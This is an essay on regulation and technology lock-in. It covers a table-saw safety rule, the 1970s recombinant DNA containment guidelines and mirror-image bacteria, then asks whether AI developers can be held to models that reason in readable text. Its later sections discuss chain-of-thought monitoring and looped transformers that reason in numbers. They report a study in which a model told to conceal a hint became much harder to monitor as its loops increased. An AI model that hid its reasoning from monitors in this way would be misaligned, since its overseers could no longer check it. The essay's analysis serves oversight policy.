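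CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates that about 49,000 people a year are treated for blade injuries, roughly 9% of them with amputations. It values the total harm at $3.97 billion. The safety device would add between $193 and $651 to the manufacturing cost of a portable saw, the cheapest and most common kind. The commission expected the rule to bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. Those figures assume that the device would prevent all the harm, but elsewhere the commission assumed it would prevent 90%. At 90%, the net benefits would be about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion a year.

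It is harder to tell how well ordinary guards already work. Since 2010 a voluntary industry standard has required better ones. The commission's study of injuries in 2017 found the risk about seven times higher on saws that did not meet the standard. If that is right, new saws are already much safer and the rule would add far less. But injuries did not decline between 2010 and 2021 as newer saws replaced old ones. The commission gave more weight to that trend, partly because careful people may be more likely to buy new saws.

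The rule did not name any company's device, but patents could have had much the same effect as naming one. Bosch sold a competing saw until SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which barred its import in January 2017 for infringing two patents. Felder, an Austrian manufacturer, had a system that senses an approaching hand and pulls the blade below the table. In 2023 the Consumer Product Safety Commission pointed to it as a sign that a mandate would encourage innovation. SawStop sued Felder the following May.

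In February 2024, SawStop offered to give up one important patent, but only once a mandate took effect, according to Industry Today. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) objected that the company owned more than 100 patents and was suing Felder over three others. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* adds that some of the patents appear to cover any system that reacts quickly enough to contact, whatever its mechanism. The owners of the Janney coupler patent, by contrast, gave up part of their rights before couplers were mandated.

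The commission left royalties out of its cost estimate, which is normal practice because a royalty transfers money without using up resources. But a bootlegger would want that transfer. On the commission's lower cost estimate, companies would sell about 540,000 saws a year under the rule, so a royalty of $50 each would be worth $27 million a year. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the SBA Office of Advocacy asked the commission, on behalf of small businesses, to include licensing costs. The commission had no power to license patents or control prices.

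Opponents of the rule had commercial interests too. Members of the Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, sell about 80% of American table saws, and injured users bear most of the cost of accidents. Yandle lists protection from technological change among the things industry wants from regulators, and the established saw makers could get it by defeating the rule.

On 20 August 2025, under new leadership, the commission announced it was dropping the proposal. In its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025), it said that such rules could give foreign competitors an unfair advantage. SawStop has had a German owner since 2017. In September the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson (2025), described the rule as an attempt by "the sole patent holder" to eliminate competition. That overstated the case, since three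 companies had sold such saws, though Bosch's was off the American market and Felder was being sued. In *NCL Blasts FTC for Undermining Table Saw Safety Standards*, the National Consumers League accused most manufacturers of resisting a proven technology.

The formal withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025. Any new attempt has to start with a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025), and the commission does not appear to have published one in 2026. Felder now sells a saw with its system in the United States from $14,998, according to Woodshop News' *Felder Brings K 700 PCS Sliding Table Saw to U.S. Market*. That gives cabinet shops a second supplier without a mandate, but it does little for hobbyists. SawStop's cheapest model cost about $900 in 2023, while ordinary portable saws started below $150.

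*Bootleggers & Baptists (2018)*, a paper by another regulatory economist, argues that the moral arguments that win can vary greatly from one administration to the next. In 2023 the commission's majority stressed preventing amputations, and in 2025 its new leadership stressed competition and consumer choice. Each argument reflected a real concern, and each had a group of companies that stood to gain from it.

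### Judging a claim from an interested party

Edison and SawStop both had a motive to exaggerate and a real hazard to point to. These questions help to judge such a claim better than the motive alone does:

- Do people with no stake get the same result? Dalziel's measurements are better evidence about alternating current than Brown's dogs.
- Does the comparison change only one thing at a time? Edison set high-voltage alternating current against low-voltage direct current.
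- Would another rule reduce the hazard and leave competitors in business? Grounding did so for household electricity.
- What is the claimant giving up, and when? SawStop offered one patent, and only after a mandate.
- Who gains if people ignore the warning? Established saw makers avoided redesigning their products.

A rule against hidden reasoning would do little harm to a developer whose best AI models already write out their reasoning, but it might badly hurt a competitor that had invested in looped transformers. It would also benefit companies that sell monitoring software. Warnings from any of these companies, including in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, therefore deserve the same questions as Edison's. The 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, which argued for monitoring chains of thought, is harder to read as one firm's sales argument because its authors came from several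 competing companies.

Developers also gain from hiding their models' written reasoning, because competitors could otherwise train their own models on it. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the full chain of thought from users. Reasoning done in numbers instead of text would be even harder to copy, because competitors would have no text to train on. A company may describe such a design as more efficient, which may be true, without mentioning this advantage.

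Concern about copying is a good reason to keep the text from the public, but a weak reason to make it unreadable to the developer's own staff or to an inspector bound to secrecy. The efficiency claim needs a fair test in which both designs do the same tasks to the same standard, and someone outside both companies measures their cost and how much a monitor can detect.

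## Imposing a restriction and knowing when to lift it: disabled bacteria in recombinant DNA research

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists warned about a new way of combining genes. Unlike the alternating current Edison opposed, the technique had harmed nobody, and they had no measurements of the risk. They asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments until someone had worked out how dangerous these were. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, issued rules that for many experiments required bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. NIH had dropped most of these requirements by 1981 because people had learned more, but the first revision took much longer than the people who wrote the rules had intended.

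### A pause, then a conference

In a recombinant DNA experiment, researchers use enzymes to cut DNA from two organisms so that the ends fit together, then let the pieces join. One piece is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own genes. The plasmid serves as the vector, which carries the foreign DNA into a host cell. As the host multiplies, it copies the foreign gene and sometimes makes the protein that the gene encodes.

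The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Researchers worried about making it resistant to antibiotics, or giving it genes for a toxin or from a virus that causes tumours. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) adds the example of a "rogue" bacterium that makes insulin, which would be useful in a tank but could be dangerous if it survived in nature.

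After a scientific meeting in 1973, the biologists Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll wrote to the National Academy of Sciences asking for a committee to study the problem, as Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* recounts. The committee, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter in July 1974. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the letter asked scientists to put off experiments that gave bacteria types of antibiotic resistance they did not already have or that joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids. It asked them only to think carefully before inserting other animal DNA.

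The letter had no legal force, yet researchers seem to have respected it. Irving Johnson, a research executive at the drug company Eli Lilly, later wrote that work, including Lilly's, stopped until after the conference the letter called for. A pause of a few months was easy to accept when few laboratories could do the work and the scientists already planned to reconsider the pause.

That conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Of the 150 people there, 52 were foreign scientists, 16 represented the press and four were lawyers. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments were still too dangerous to attempt. But estimating the risk required knowledge of infectious disease, and most of them were molecular biologists who knew little about it.

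### The containment grid

NIH's advisory committee did not agree on detailed rules until December 1975. Members compared three drafts line by line and voted on each item. Donald Fredrickson, who was NIH's director at the time, described this in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* as scaling "conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". The committee admitted that the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". It split 8 to 4 over how to treat DNA from the embryos of cold-blooded vertebrates such as frogs.

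The June 1976 guidelines used two scales. Physical containment began at P1, an ordinary laboratory where people followed good working practices. P2 added restricted access and precautions against airborne droplets. P3 required inward airflow and ventilated cabinets for handling the bacteria. P4 required a sealed suite with airlocks and showers.

The levels of biological containment described the bacterium. EK1 was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* kept in laboratories for decades that does not usually settle in the human gut, even in large doses. EK2 was a deliberately disabled version. EK3 was a disabled strain that had also passed tests in animals or people. The table shows where the guidelines placed DNA from various sources.

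| | EK1: ordinary K-12 | EK2: crippled strain | EK3: crippled and further tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P1** | Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | | |
| **P2** | Most plants | Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates; bacteria that do not exchange genes with *E. coli* | |
| **P3** | Bacteria that do not exchange genes with *E. coli* | Birds and mammals other than primates | Primates; animal viruses |
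| **P4** | | Primates; animal viruses | |

Where an entry appears twice, a laboratory could trade one kind of containment for the other. A disabled host is a form of inherent safety, unlike a sealed room. The containment level generally rose the more closely the DNA's source was related to humans, because human-like DNA was more likely to carry viruses that infect people or to produce proteins that affect them. NIH banned some work, including the release of altered organisms into the environment.

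The grid was stricter in practice than it looks. Nobody had built an EK3 strain, so any experiment needing one was under a moratorium, as Fredrickson acknowledged. Experiments with primate DNA could instead be done in a P4 laboratory, but very few existed.

An EK2 host had to have at most a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory with the inserted DNA. A dense culture holds about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so at that rate about ten would survive a one-millilitre spill. NIH expected foreign genes to slow growth, so that natural competitors would displace the bacteria. In its example, a strain started as 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than competitors that divided every hour. NIH estimated that the strain would shrink to one cell in a million in about eight days, although the correct figure is closer to ten.

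This limit worked as a performance standard that a laboratory could measure. If 300 million cells go into a hostile environment and none survives, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true survival rate is below one in 100 million. A third of a millilitre of dense culture contains that many cells. The weak point was the choice of environment, because a strain that died in one test might survive somewhere the tester had not considered. NIH left the details of the tests open while researchers gained experience.

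### Roy Curtiss's chi-1776

Some people at Asilomar expected a disabled strain within weeks. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, needed more than a year to produce one, which he named chi-1776 for the bicentennial of American independence.

Curtiss removed functions that the bacterium would need outside the laboratory. Chi-1776 cannot make diaminopimelic acid, a building block of its cell wall that human tissue does not supply, so a growing cell bursts without it. It also cannot make thymine, one of the four bases of DNA, and bile in the gut kills it. In an early version, cells survived without diaminopimelic acid by coating themselves in slime, so Curtiss deleted the genes they needed for this. The same deletion removed a DNA repair gene, which made the strain sensitive to ultraviolet light.

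Mutations can reverse, so Curtiss's patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, recommends deleting genes or disabling each function with two separate mutations. If each mutation reverses in one cell in ten million, both will reverse in only one cell in 100 trillion, provided the reversals are independent. The same condition applies when calculating the chance that both engines of a twin-engine aircraft will fail.

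In Curtiss's tests, the strain did not survive passage through rats' intestines. NIH's committee first approved an EK2 system in April 1976, fourteen months after Asilomar. Curtiss sat on that committee, so he had a stake in the standard he was trying to meet, but other laboratories could repeat his counts. *Bactericidal activity of human serum against Escherichia coli chi1776* (Alexander, Alexander and Curtiss, 1980) later reported that blood serum from both healthy and ill people killed the strain. Curtiss and his colleagues tested this because laboratories might work with the strain near hospital patients.

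The qualities that made chi-1776 safe also made it hard to use. The strain's entry in the German culture collection DSMZ, *DSM 3804*, lists five nutrients it needs and warns that it is sensitive to ultraviolet light, body temperature and traces of detergent, so badly rinsed glassware could spoil an experiment. NIH had warned in 1976 that crippled bacteria might grow too poorly for some research. The strain took up foreign DNA readily, but researchers eventually gave it up for others that were easier to work with, according to *Safety by design*, a review of safety in synthetic biology.

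Many laboratory strains still cannot make a particular nutrient, and this weakness has lasted because it is useful to researchers. They can put the missing gene on a plasmid and withhold the nutrient, which kills every cell that has not kept the plasmid.

### The insulin gene and the uncertified plasmid

NIH had to certify vectors as well as hosts. Early in 1977, groups at Harvard and at the University of California, San Francisco, were trying to clone the rat insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, in San Francisco, succeeded using a new plasmid, pBR322, that NIH's committee had endorsed but NIH had not yet certified. His department head, William Rutter, discussed this with an NIH official, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on Rutter's recommendation. After NIH certified another plasmid on 18 April, Ullrich repeated the work with it. The replacement was technically inferior and, by one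 account, less safe.

Rutter and a colleague announced the result at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt. The public learned of the first attempt that autumn from reports such as Science News' *Insulin Gene Researchers Admit Breach of Rules* (1977). The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that scientists were by then questioning how the Californians had finished so far ahead of the Harvard group.

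The experiment created no hazard, and NIH certified pBR322 in July. But a group that waited for each vector to be certified could lose a race to one that didn't, and the system relied on researchers to report their own violations. Certification had also fallen behind the science, so obeying the rule meant using a vector that was probably no safer than pBR322.

### The evidence that loosened the rules

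NIH had promised to review the guidelines at least once a year but had not set a procedure for changing them. Fredrickson thought they clearly needed revision within six months, yet they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. Anyone drafting a rule on how AI models reason would have to decide in advance how the rule can be changed.

The first argument for loosening the restrictions came from specialists in infectious disease, whom the molecular biologists had mostly left out. In June 1977 they met other scientists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about K-12. They thought it very improbable that an inserted fragment would supply what K-12 lacked, because causing an epidemic takes many genes working together. Some of this evidence was not new, since the 1976 guidelines cite two 1975 studies of K-12 passing through the human gut.

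In the same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain stretches of DNA that a cell must edit out before it can make a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so most genes taken directly from an animal would not produce a working protein in *E. coli*.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested the danger more directly by inserting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and giving the bacteria to mice under P4 conditions. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. One opponent of the research had sued in May 1977 to stop this experiment, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth had sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. In March 1978 the court in the first case refused to block the study, which was one of the few experiments that could show whether the opponents were right.

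NIH's committee presented its revision in September 1977. Fredrickson held a two-day hearing in December, published the revised text in July 1978, and took part in another hearing that September. The new rules took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others, and set out a procedure for further changes, including abolishing the guidelines. In 1980 NIH allowed most experiments with K-12 at the lowest containment levels, and by 1981 it had exempted most of them.

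Some critics thought this was too fast. Fredrickson recalled that most of them objected to the procedure, though some challenged particular containment levels. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had warned in 1976 that nobody can recall a new form of life. After the polyoma experiment, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued that the researchers had played down signs of risk, since some of the purified recombinant DNA could infect mice when injected. This was a reasonable objection to calling the technique harmless, but it did not show that living bacteria would spread the virus.

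Others thought the rules had never been needed. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter and came to regret it. Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, argued that bacteria burdened with foreign genes would lose out to wild ones, as NIH's own calculation suggested. Nobody has traced an epidemic to this research, which supports their view. But the signatories could not have known this in 1974, and a short pause did little harm. The better criticism is that they should have consulted infection specialists before writing a detailed code, and made the code easier to change.

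Britain had set minimum rules and let a central advisory group develop them case by case, while NIH wrote detailed requirements for each type of experiment. American scientists had also resisted letting local committees second-guess their protocols, so even small changes had to wait for NIH. The critics demanded hearings and impact statements to prevent a careless decision, but those demands also delayed the correction of rules that had turned out to be too strict.

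### What held the restriction in place

The NIH guidelines (1976) could bind only NIH's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. These included most academic researchers in the field, and a university that broke the rules risked its grants. Each institution needed a biohazards committee to certify its facilities every year, and NIH inspected P4 laboratories itself. Researchers also knew what their competitors were doing. Fear of harsher laws gave them another reason to comply. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties. Scientists lobbied against them, and none passed.

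NIH did use its power to withhold funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without the approval he needed at home, and NIH withdrew some of his funding. It had no such power over scientists paid by a company or a foreign government.

The rules did not bind private companies, although many said they followed them. Companies had a commercial reason to cooperate, since an accident could have led to the legislation they wanted to avoid. Johnson recalled that Lilly's work on human insulin began before there were federal guidelines for large-scale production. Other federal research agencies adopted the rules for the work they supported. In 1977, after a local moratorium on the riskier experiments, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the rules binding on everyone in the city.

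The rules also affected which method researchers chose. In 1978, a Harvard team that wanted to clone human insulin DNA had to travel to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England. A rival team from the company Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre in California avoided most of the restrictions on human DNA by building the gene chemically, and it made human insulin first. The chemical gene was safer because it did not come from human tissue that might carry viruses, so in this case the rules helped a safer method to win.

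NIH removed most of the original restrictions but kept the system for reviewing experiments. In 1982 its committee rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary, and according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), every institution with NIH money for recombinant DNA research must still follow them. Most routine cloning is exempt, so the rules now apply mainly to experiments that involve dangerous organisms or human patients.

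### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024 an international group of 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to build mirror-image bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by shape, so they might miss such a bacterium, and so might the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that the scientists published a 299-page technical report with their article and thought the ability to build such bacteria was at least a decade away.

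Some of them had earlier considered building such an organism a worthy goal. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two projects working towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now pursuing mirror bacteria.

At Falmouth in 1977, infection specialists reassured the molecular biologists. Synthetic biologists interested in mirror bacteria instead became less enthusiastic as they talked to scientists in other fields, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. The risk is still very uncertain. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026) reports that British government advisers think a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules could help it evade immunity but also make ordinary cells harder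 to infect.

By autumn 2026 institutions had responded mainly with studies and meetings. The US National Academies held a workshop and published *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued a warning, and Singapore hosted an international conference on 28 September. In July the research institute RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which recommends openness and early talks with China, arguing that secrecy is infeasible and that an agreement among allies alone could provoke a race. None of these documents binds a laboratory. Funders could follow NIH's example and make the restriction a condition of their grants, but funders in every country able to do the work would have to do the same.

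Giving up mirror bacteria should be a smaller sacrifice than keeping the 1974 pause in place would have been. Recombinant DNA was a general tool that laboratories everywhere wanted, while most of the expected benefits of mirror biology, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, come from individual molecules that the scientists do not want to restrict. The scientists also have time to agree on rules before anyone has invested heavily.

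Lifting the restriction on mirror bacteria would be harder. In the 1970s researchers could put genes into a weakened bacterium in a sealed room and see what happened. A mirror version of chi-1776 would be less reassuring, because building it would show others most of what they needed to build a robust one. Evidence would have to come from indirect tests, such as tests of how immune cells react to mirror molecules. The scientists have said that only convincing evidence of safety should change their position, but nobody yet has the job of deciding when the evidence is good enough, as NIH's committee did.

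## What holds a technology in place, and whether AI training methods have it

Nobody has built mirror-image bacteria, so only a continuing agreement can keep laboratories from trying. Automatic couplers needed no such effort to stay in use after 1903, because nearly every railroad car had one and a railroad that went back to links and pins could not have exchanged cars with its neighbours. A preference for AI models that reason in readable text would be much easier to maintain if it became entrenched in the same way. Whether it can depends on what kept coupler, reactor and airliner designs in place, and on whether the same forces act on how companies build AI.

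### Equipment that lasts for decades, and models that lead for weeks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a power reactor for up to 40 years at first, and may extend the licence to 60 years and then to 80. Two reactors at St Lucie, Florida, may now run until 2056 and 2063, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC clears St Lucie 1 and 2 for 80-years operation*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves St. Lucie SLRs* (2026) reports that the commission had renewed 18 reactor licences in 15 months. If every plant ran for 80 years and their ages were evenly spread, a country that changed designs only as plants wore out would need 40 years to replace half of them.

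Airliners usually fly for 20 to 30 years, and their designs last longer, since Boeing still adds new versions of the 737 to a certificate issued in 1967. American freight cars can run for more than 50 years. Their owners needed special federal approval to run them past that age until 2026, when the Federal Railroad Administration's *Repealing Special Approval Requirement for Freight Cars More Than 50 Years Old* replaced that requirement with a duty to notify the agency.

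Leading AI models keep their lead for a much shorter time. The research institute Epoch AI ranks models on an index built from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, and no later model has led for more than 98 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so some of the real leads were probably longer.

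Competitors also catch up quickly. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

These figures describe individual products, while the 80-year figure for a reactor limits a whole design path. Seventeen models can succeed one another without a change of path, and nearly all leading models since GPT-4 have been transformers trained first on human writing. The rapid turnover shows only that AI developers get a chance to change the design with each new model, while a utility with a new reactor may not get another chance in its managers' lifetimes.

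### The forces compared

| Force | How it held earlier designs | How far it holds an AI design |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived equipment | A reactor cannot change its coolant | Weakly, because the same chips can train many kinds of model |
| Compatibility | A coupler needs a matching coupler on the next car | Hardly at all, because users exchange only text with a model |
| Learning by doing | Each light-water plant made the next one cheaper | Moderately, but much of the experience carries over to a new design |
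| Certification | Boeing kept selling a design with an old certificate | Hardly at all, because no agency certifies architectures before release |
| Trained staff | Pilots train on one type of aircraft | Weakly, because engineers use the same programming tools for each design |
| Supply chains | Reactors need fuel made for their type | Strongly for transformers and human text, weakly for readable reasoning |

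Data centres are expensive and last for years, but companies can train different kinds of model in them. Their chips mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and such multiplications make up most of the computation in both ordinary and looped transformers. Raschka cites a statement by the head of the chip maker Nvidia that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia processors. OpenAI could train a quite different model on the same machines by running different software.

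Compatibility requirements still do much to keep unsafe cars off the railroads. Industry rules bar more than 70 categories of component from cars that pass between companies, and bar cars over 50 years old unless an engineering committee approves them, according to the trade associations AAR and ASLRRA. The associations cited these rules when they asked the government to drop its own age limit. They had an interest in fewer regulations, but their argument has some merit, because a railroad that refuses an unsafe car protects its own trains. AI has no similar check. If a developer switches to a model that reasons in numbers rather than text, the customer's software still sends and receives text, so it keeps working.

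### How a looped transformer works and what it saves

Looped transformers show how few obstacles there are to changing a model's design. They repeat some or all of their layers with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what a layer does. If *F* layers run once and *L* layers run *T* times, each token gets *F* + (*T* × *L*) layers' worth of processing. Ouro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layers' worth. Huginn, a 2025 research model, runs two layers once at each end and loops four in between, for 36 layers' worth with eight loops and 260 with 64.

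The idea dates from 2018, when researchers published a design called the Universal Transformer. It mainly reduces the memory needed for the weights. The table compares the small model Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, with two ordinary designs.

| | 22 layers, run once | 22 layers, run twice | 44 layers, run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of weights to store | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Layers of processing per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |
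| Layers of cache per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |

The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, which the model uses to generate each new one. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the two passes. That halved the cache's size, but the model performed worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

Looping doesn't save time either. Each loop needs the result of the one before, so more loops mean slower output. *LoopFold* (Song, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by training a small predictor to guess the input to later loops, so that those loops can start early.

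More passes give a model more steps to work something out, but no more room to store facts. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) compared three models trained on the same data: a looped model with 1.4 billion weights, an ordinary model of the same size, and an ordinary model with 3.9 billion. On school mathematics problems, the looped model and the larger ordinary model both scored 83%, and the smaller one scored 69%. On a test of common sense, the looped model scored 59%, close to the smaller model's 57% and well short of the larger one's 68%. The looped model took about 40% more computing to train than the larger model.

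Researchers disagree about whether looping layers is better than building distinct ones when both designs get the same amount of computing. One group estimated that running a layer *r* times is worth about *r* to the power of 0.46 separate layers. Two passes would be worth about 1.4 layers and four passes about 1.9, so a developer would do better to build distinct layers. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, objects that the looped model in this comparison also had fewer weights. Its test looped the middle half of the layers twice and matched the two designs on computing, weights and cache. The looped models reached the same accuracy in predicting text with 6.8% to 18% less training computation.

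If that estimate held for the largest models, a developer who refused to use looped models would forgo $68 million to $180 million in savings on a $1 billion training run. That is a real cost for safety, though modest compared with the cost of replacing a refinery unit or a reactor. The estimate might not hold, because the largest models now take more than 100,000 times as much computing to train as the ones in the study. Marchenko and colleagues also note that most other recent work finds that looped models perform worse than ordinary ones given equal computing.

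### A cheap switch, and how fast it spread

A developer can convert an ordinary model into a looped one instead of training one from scratch. Marchenko and colleagues did this with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using less than 1% of the computing that its original training had needed. When they simply ran its layers again, the later passes made its predictions slightly worse. The later passes improved the predictions when each new pass received a blend of the original token and the previous pass's output, with one extra learned number setting the proportions.

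On most tests, the converted model beat a copy of the original that had received the same additional training. But Qwen3-4B-Base, an ordinary model that uses somewhat more computing to write its answers, was still stronger. Nanbeige's developers found that training a looped model from scratch worked better than converting one. This low-compute conversion therefore gives a modest gain, which researchers have shown only on small models.

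Others have used similar methods. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converts an open model with about a billion weights and varies the number of loops at random during training, so the finished model can run with more or fewer. Zhang published a new design online in September 2026 (*Recurrent Looped Transformer*), with papers in English and Chinese, and acknowledged that its benefits were still unproven. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) cites about twenty papers on looping and closely related designs.

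When France changed to light-water reactors, it had to obtain a licence from Westinghouse and then spend years building plants. A researcher who wants to try looping can read a paper, download someone's model and often their code, and rent the chips. This makes a published AI method hard to contain. An agreement among the leading developers would not stop a university or a start-up from converting an already released model.

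Newer methods also reduce the computation needed to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released in April 2026, took less than half as many, yet the model scores about 24 points higher on Epoch AI's index. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

### The hardware lottery

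The strongest case for lock-in in AI concerns chips. In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example was neural networks. Researchers had the basic training method by the 1980s, but the processors of the time ran it badly. The method became widely used only after researchers began running it on graphics chips, which were made for video games and do many simple calculations at once. In one comparison Hooker cites, a 2012 system used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips.

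Transformers have since become the favoured design. Chip makers tune their products to them, and in 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that would run only transformers. Software has also adapted to them. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran the looped model Ouro on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Ouro can stop looping early on easy tokens, but vLLM does not support this, so every token went through all the loops. A company that wanted to save that computation would have to write the missing software itself.

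This is a much smaller obstacle than the one facing a reactor that needs a new kind of fuel. Looped transformers are still transformers, so they keep most of the advantage that chips give transformers. The hardware lottery makes it difficult to abandon transformers, but a developer can make a model's reasoning less readable while still using one.

Chips do give readable reasoning some protection against one kind of design. The text already exists during training, so a transformer, looped or not, can process all the tokens in a passage at once. Zhang's design instead carries its internal state from each token to the next, which lets it continue a line of reasoning in numbers without writing it down. Part of the model therefore has to process the tokens in order, so a 4,000-token passage takes 4,000 consecutive steps on chips whose main strength is doing thousands of things at the same time.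 Zhang proposes training on many passages side by side to use more of the chips' capacity, but says the design's efficiency has yet to be shown.

This protection is accidental, and it would disappear if engineers solved the problem or chips changed. Raschka describes another 2026 design that passes the previous token's final numbers into the next step. In a model with about a billion weights, it shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without reducing accuracy. The effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, so it is too early to say whether such designs will replace written reasoning.

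### Know-how and very expensive training runs

Experience keeps developers with familiar designs, and published papers do not fully show how. Looped models, for example, can fail in training without any obvious sign. Some learn when to stop looping, and in several of Marchenko and colleagues' runs the model learned early to stop after the first pass. It then trained as an ordinary transformer, and the usual measure of progress looked normal. The team found that it could prevent this by starting with smaller adjustments to the weights and penalising the model more for always stopping at the same point.

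A reactor builder could keep such a lesson within the firm, but this team published it. The leading AI developers still keep a lot secret, including how they select training data and how they reward good answers. Raschka thinks better data and training recipes explain most of GPT-6 Astra's strength. If so, the most valuable know-how would mostly carry over to a looped model, so it is a weak reason to stay with the old design.

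The cost of training is a better reason for caution. Epoch AI's rough estimate of the cost of training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is about 50 times its figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A firm spending that much on one run will hesitate to use an architecture that might fail halfway through. But it can reduce the risk by first testing the architecture on a series of small models, as *SMELT* did with four sizes.

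So few companies can afford the largest training runs that a government or an industry agreement would have to deal with only a handful. This makes a preference easier to introduce, just as France could change reactors more easily because it had a single state-owned utility. It does not ensure that the preference will last, since each company could still profit by abandoning it.

### Why an architecture is harder to inspect than a reactor

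A power reactor is a large building that takes years to construct, and its fuel and coolant show what type it is. A model is a file of weights and a program that uses them, and outsiders can see only what it writes, how fast and at what price. Speed reveals little about the design, since Marchenko and colleagues found that a looped model, which runs the same layers more than once, writes as fast as an ordinary one that does the same amount of computing. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of computation in the company's leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That description would fit both a model that ran the same layers twice and one with twice as many layers.

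An inspector who could read the company's code would find a loop easily, but whoever runs the model can sometimes change the number of loops later. Wang and colleagues ran the Ouro models with four, six and eight loops and measured their monitorability. When they gave the smaller model a hint and told it to conceal that it had used it, its monitorability score on logic puzzles fell from 77.9% with four loops to 41.8% with eight, although the extra loops made little difference on five of the eight kinds of task. Looped models also did not score clearly worse than ordinary models of similar size or depth, so a ban on looping might miss the real problem. To enforce a limit on the number of loops, an inspector would need to check the system in daily use as well as the trained model.

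### Whether a preference would sustain itself

In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a small early push can permanently settle a market because each purchase makes the leading design more valuable to the next buyer. This effect seems close to zero for the choice between written and hidden reasoning, so each developer would choose whichever design looks better at the time, regardless of what others chose. A government that wanted the safer design would have to pay to offset any disadvantage in every generation of models, though the amount need not grow as it did for reactors.

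Developers currently keep written reasoning, mostly without enforcement, because it makes models more capable and because they still train on human writing, for which they have no comparable substitute. Neither reason makes it hard to switch to another design. If a design that reasoned in numbers became clearly cheaper or better, a developer could probably adopt it in its next model, and competitors could follow within months.

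A preference for readable reasoning on safety grounds would therefore need continuous enforcement, with checks on every new model and on how companies run it. But the lack of lock-in also helps regulators. A government that decided in 1975 that light-water reactors were a mistake would have faced dozens of plants with decades left to run. A government that acts late on AI could still change the next generation of models, though open-weight models already released would stay in circulation.

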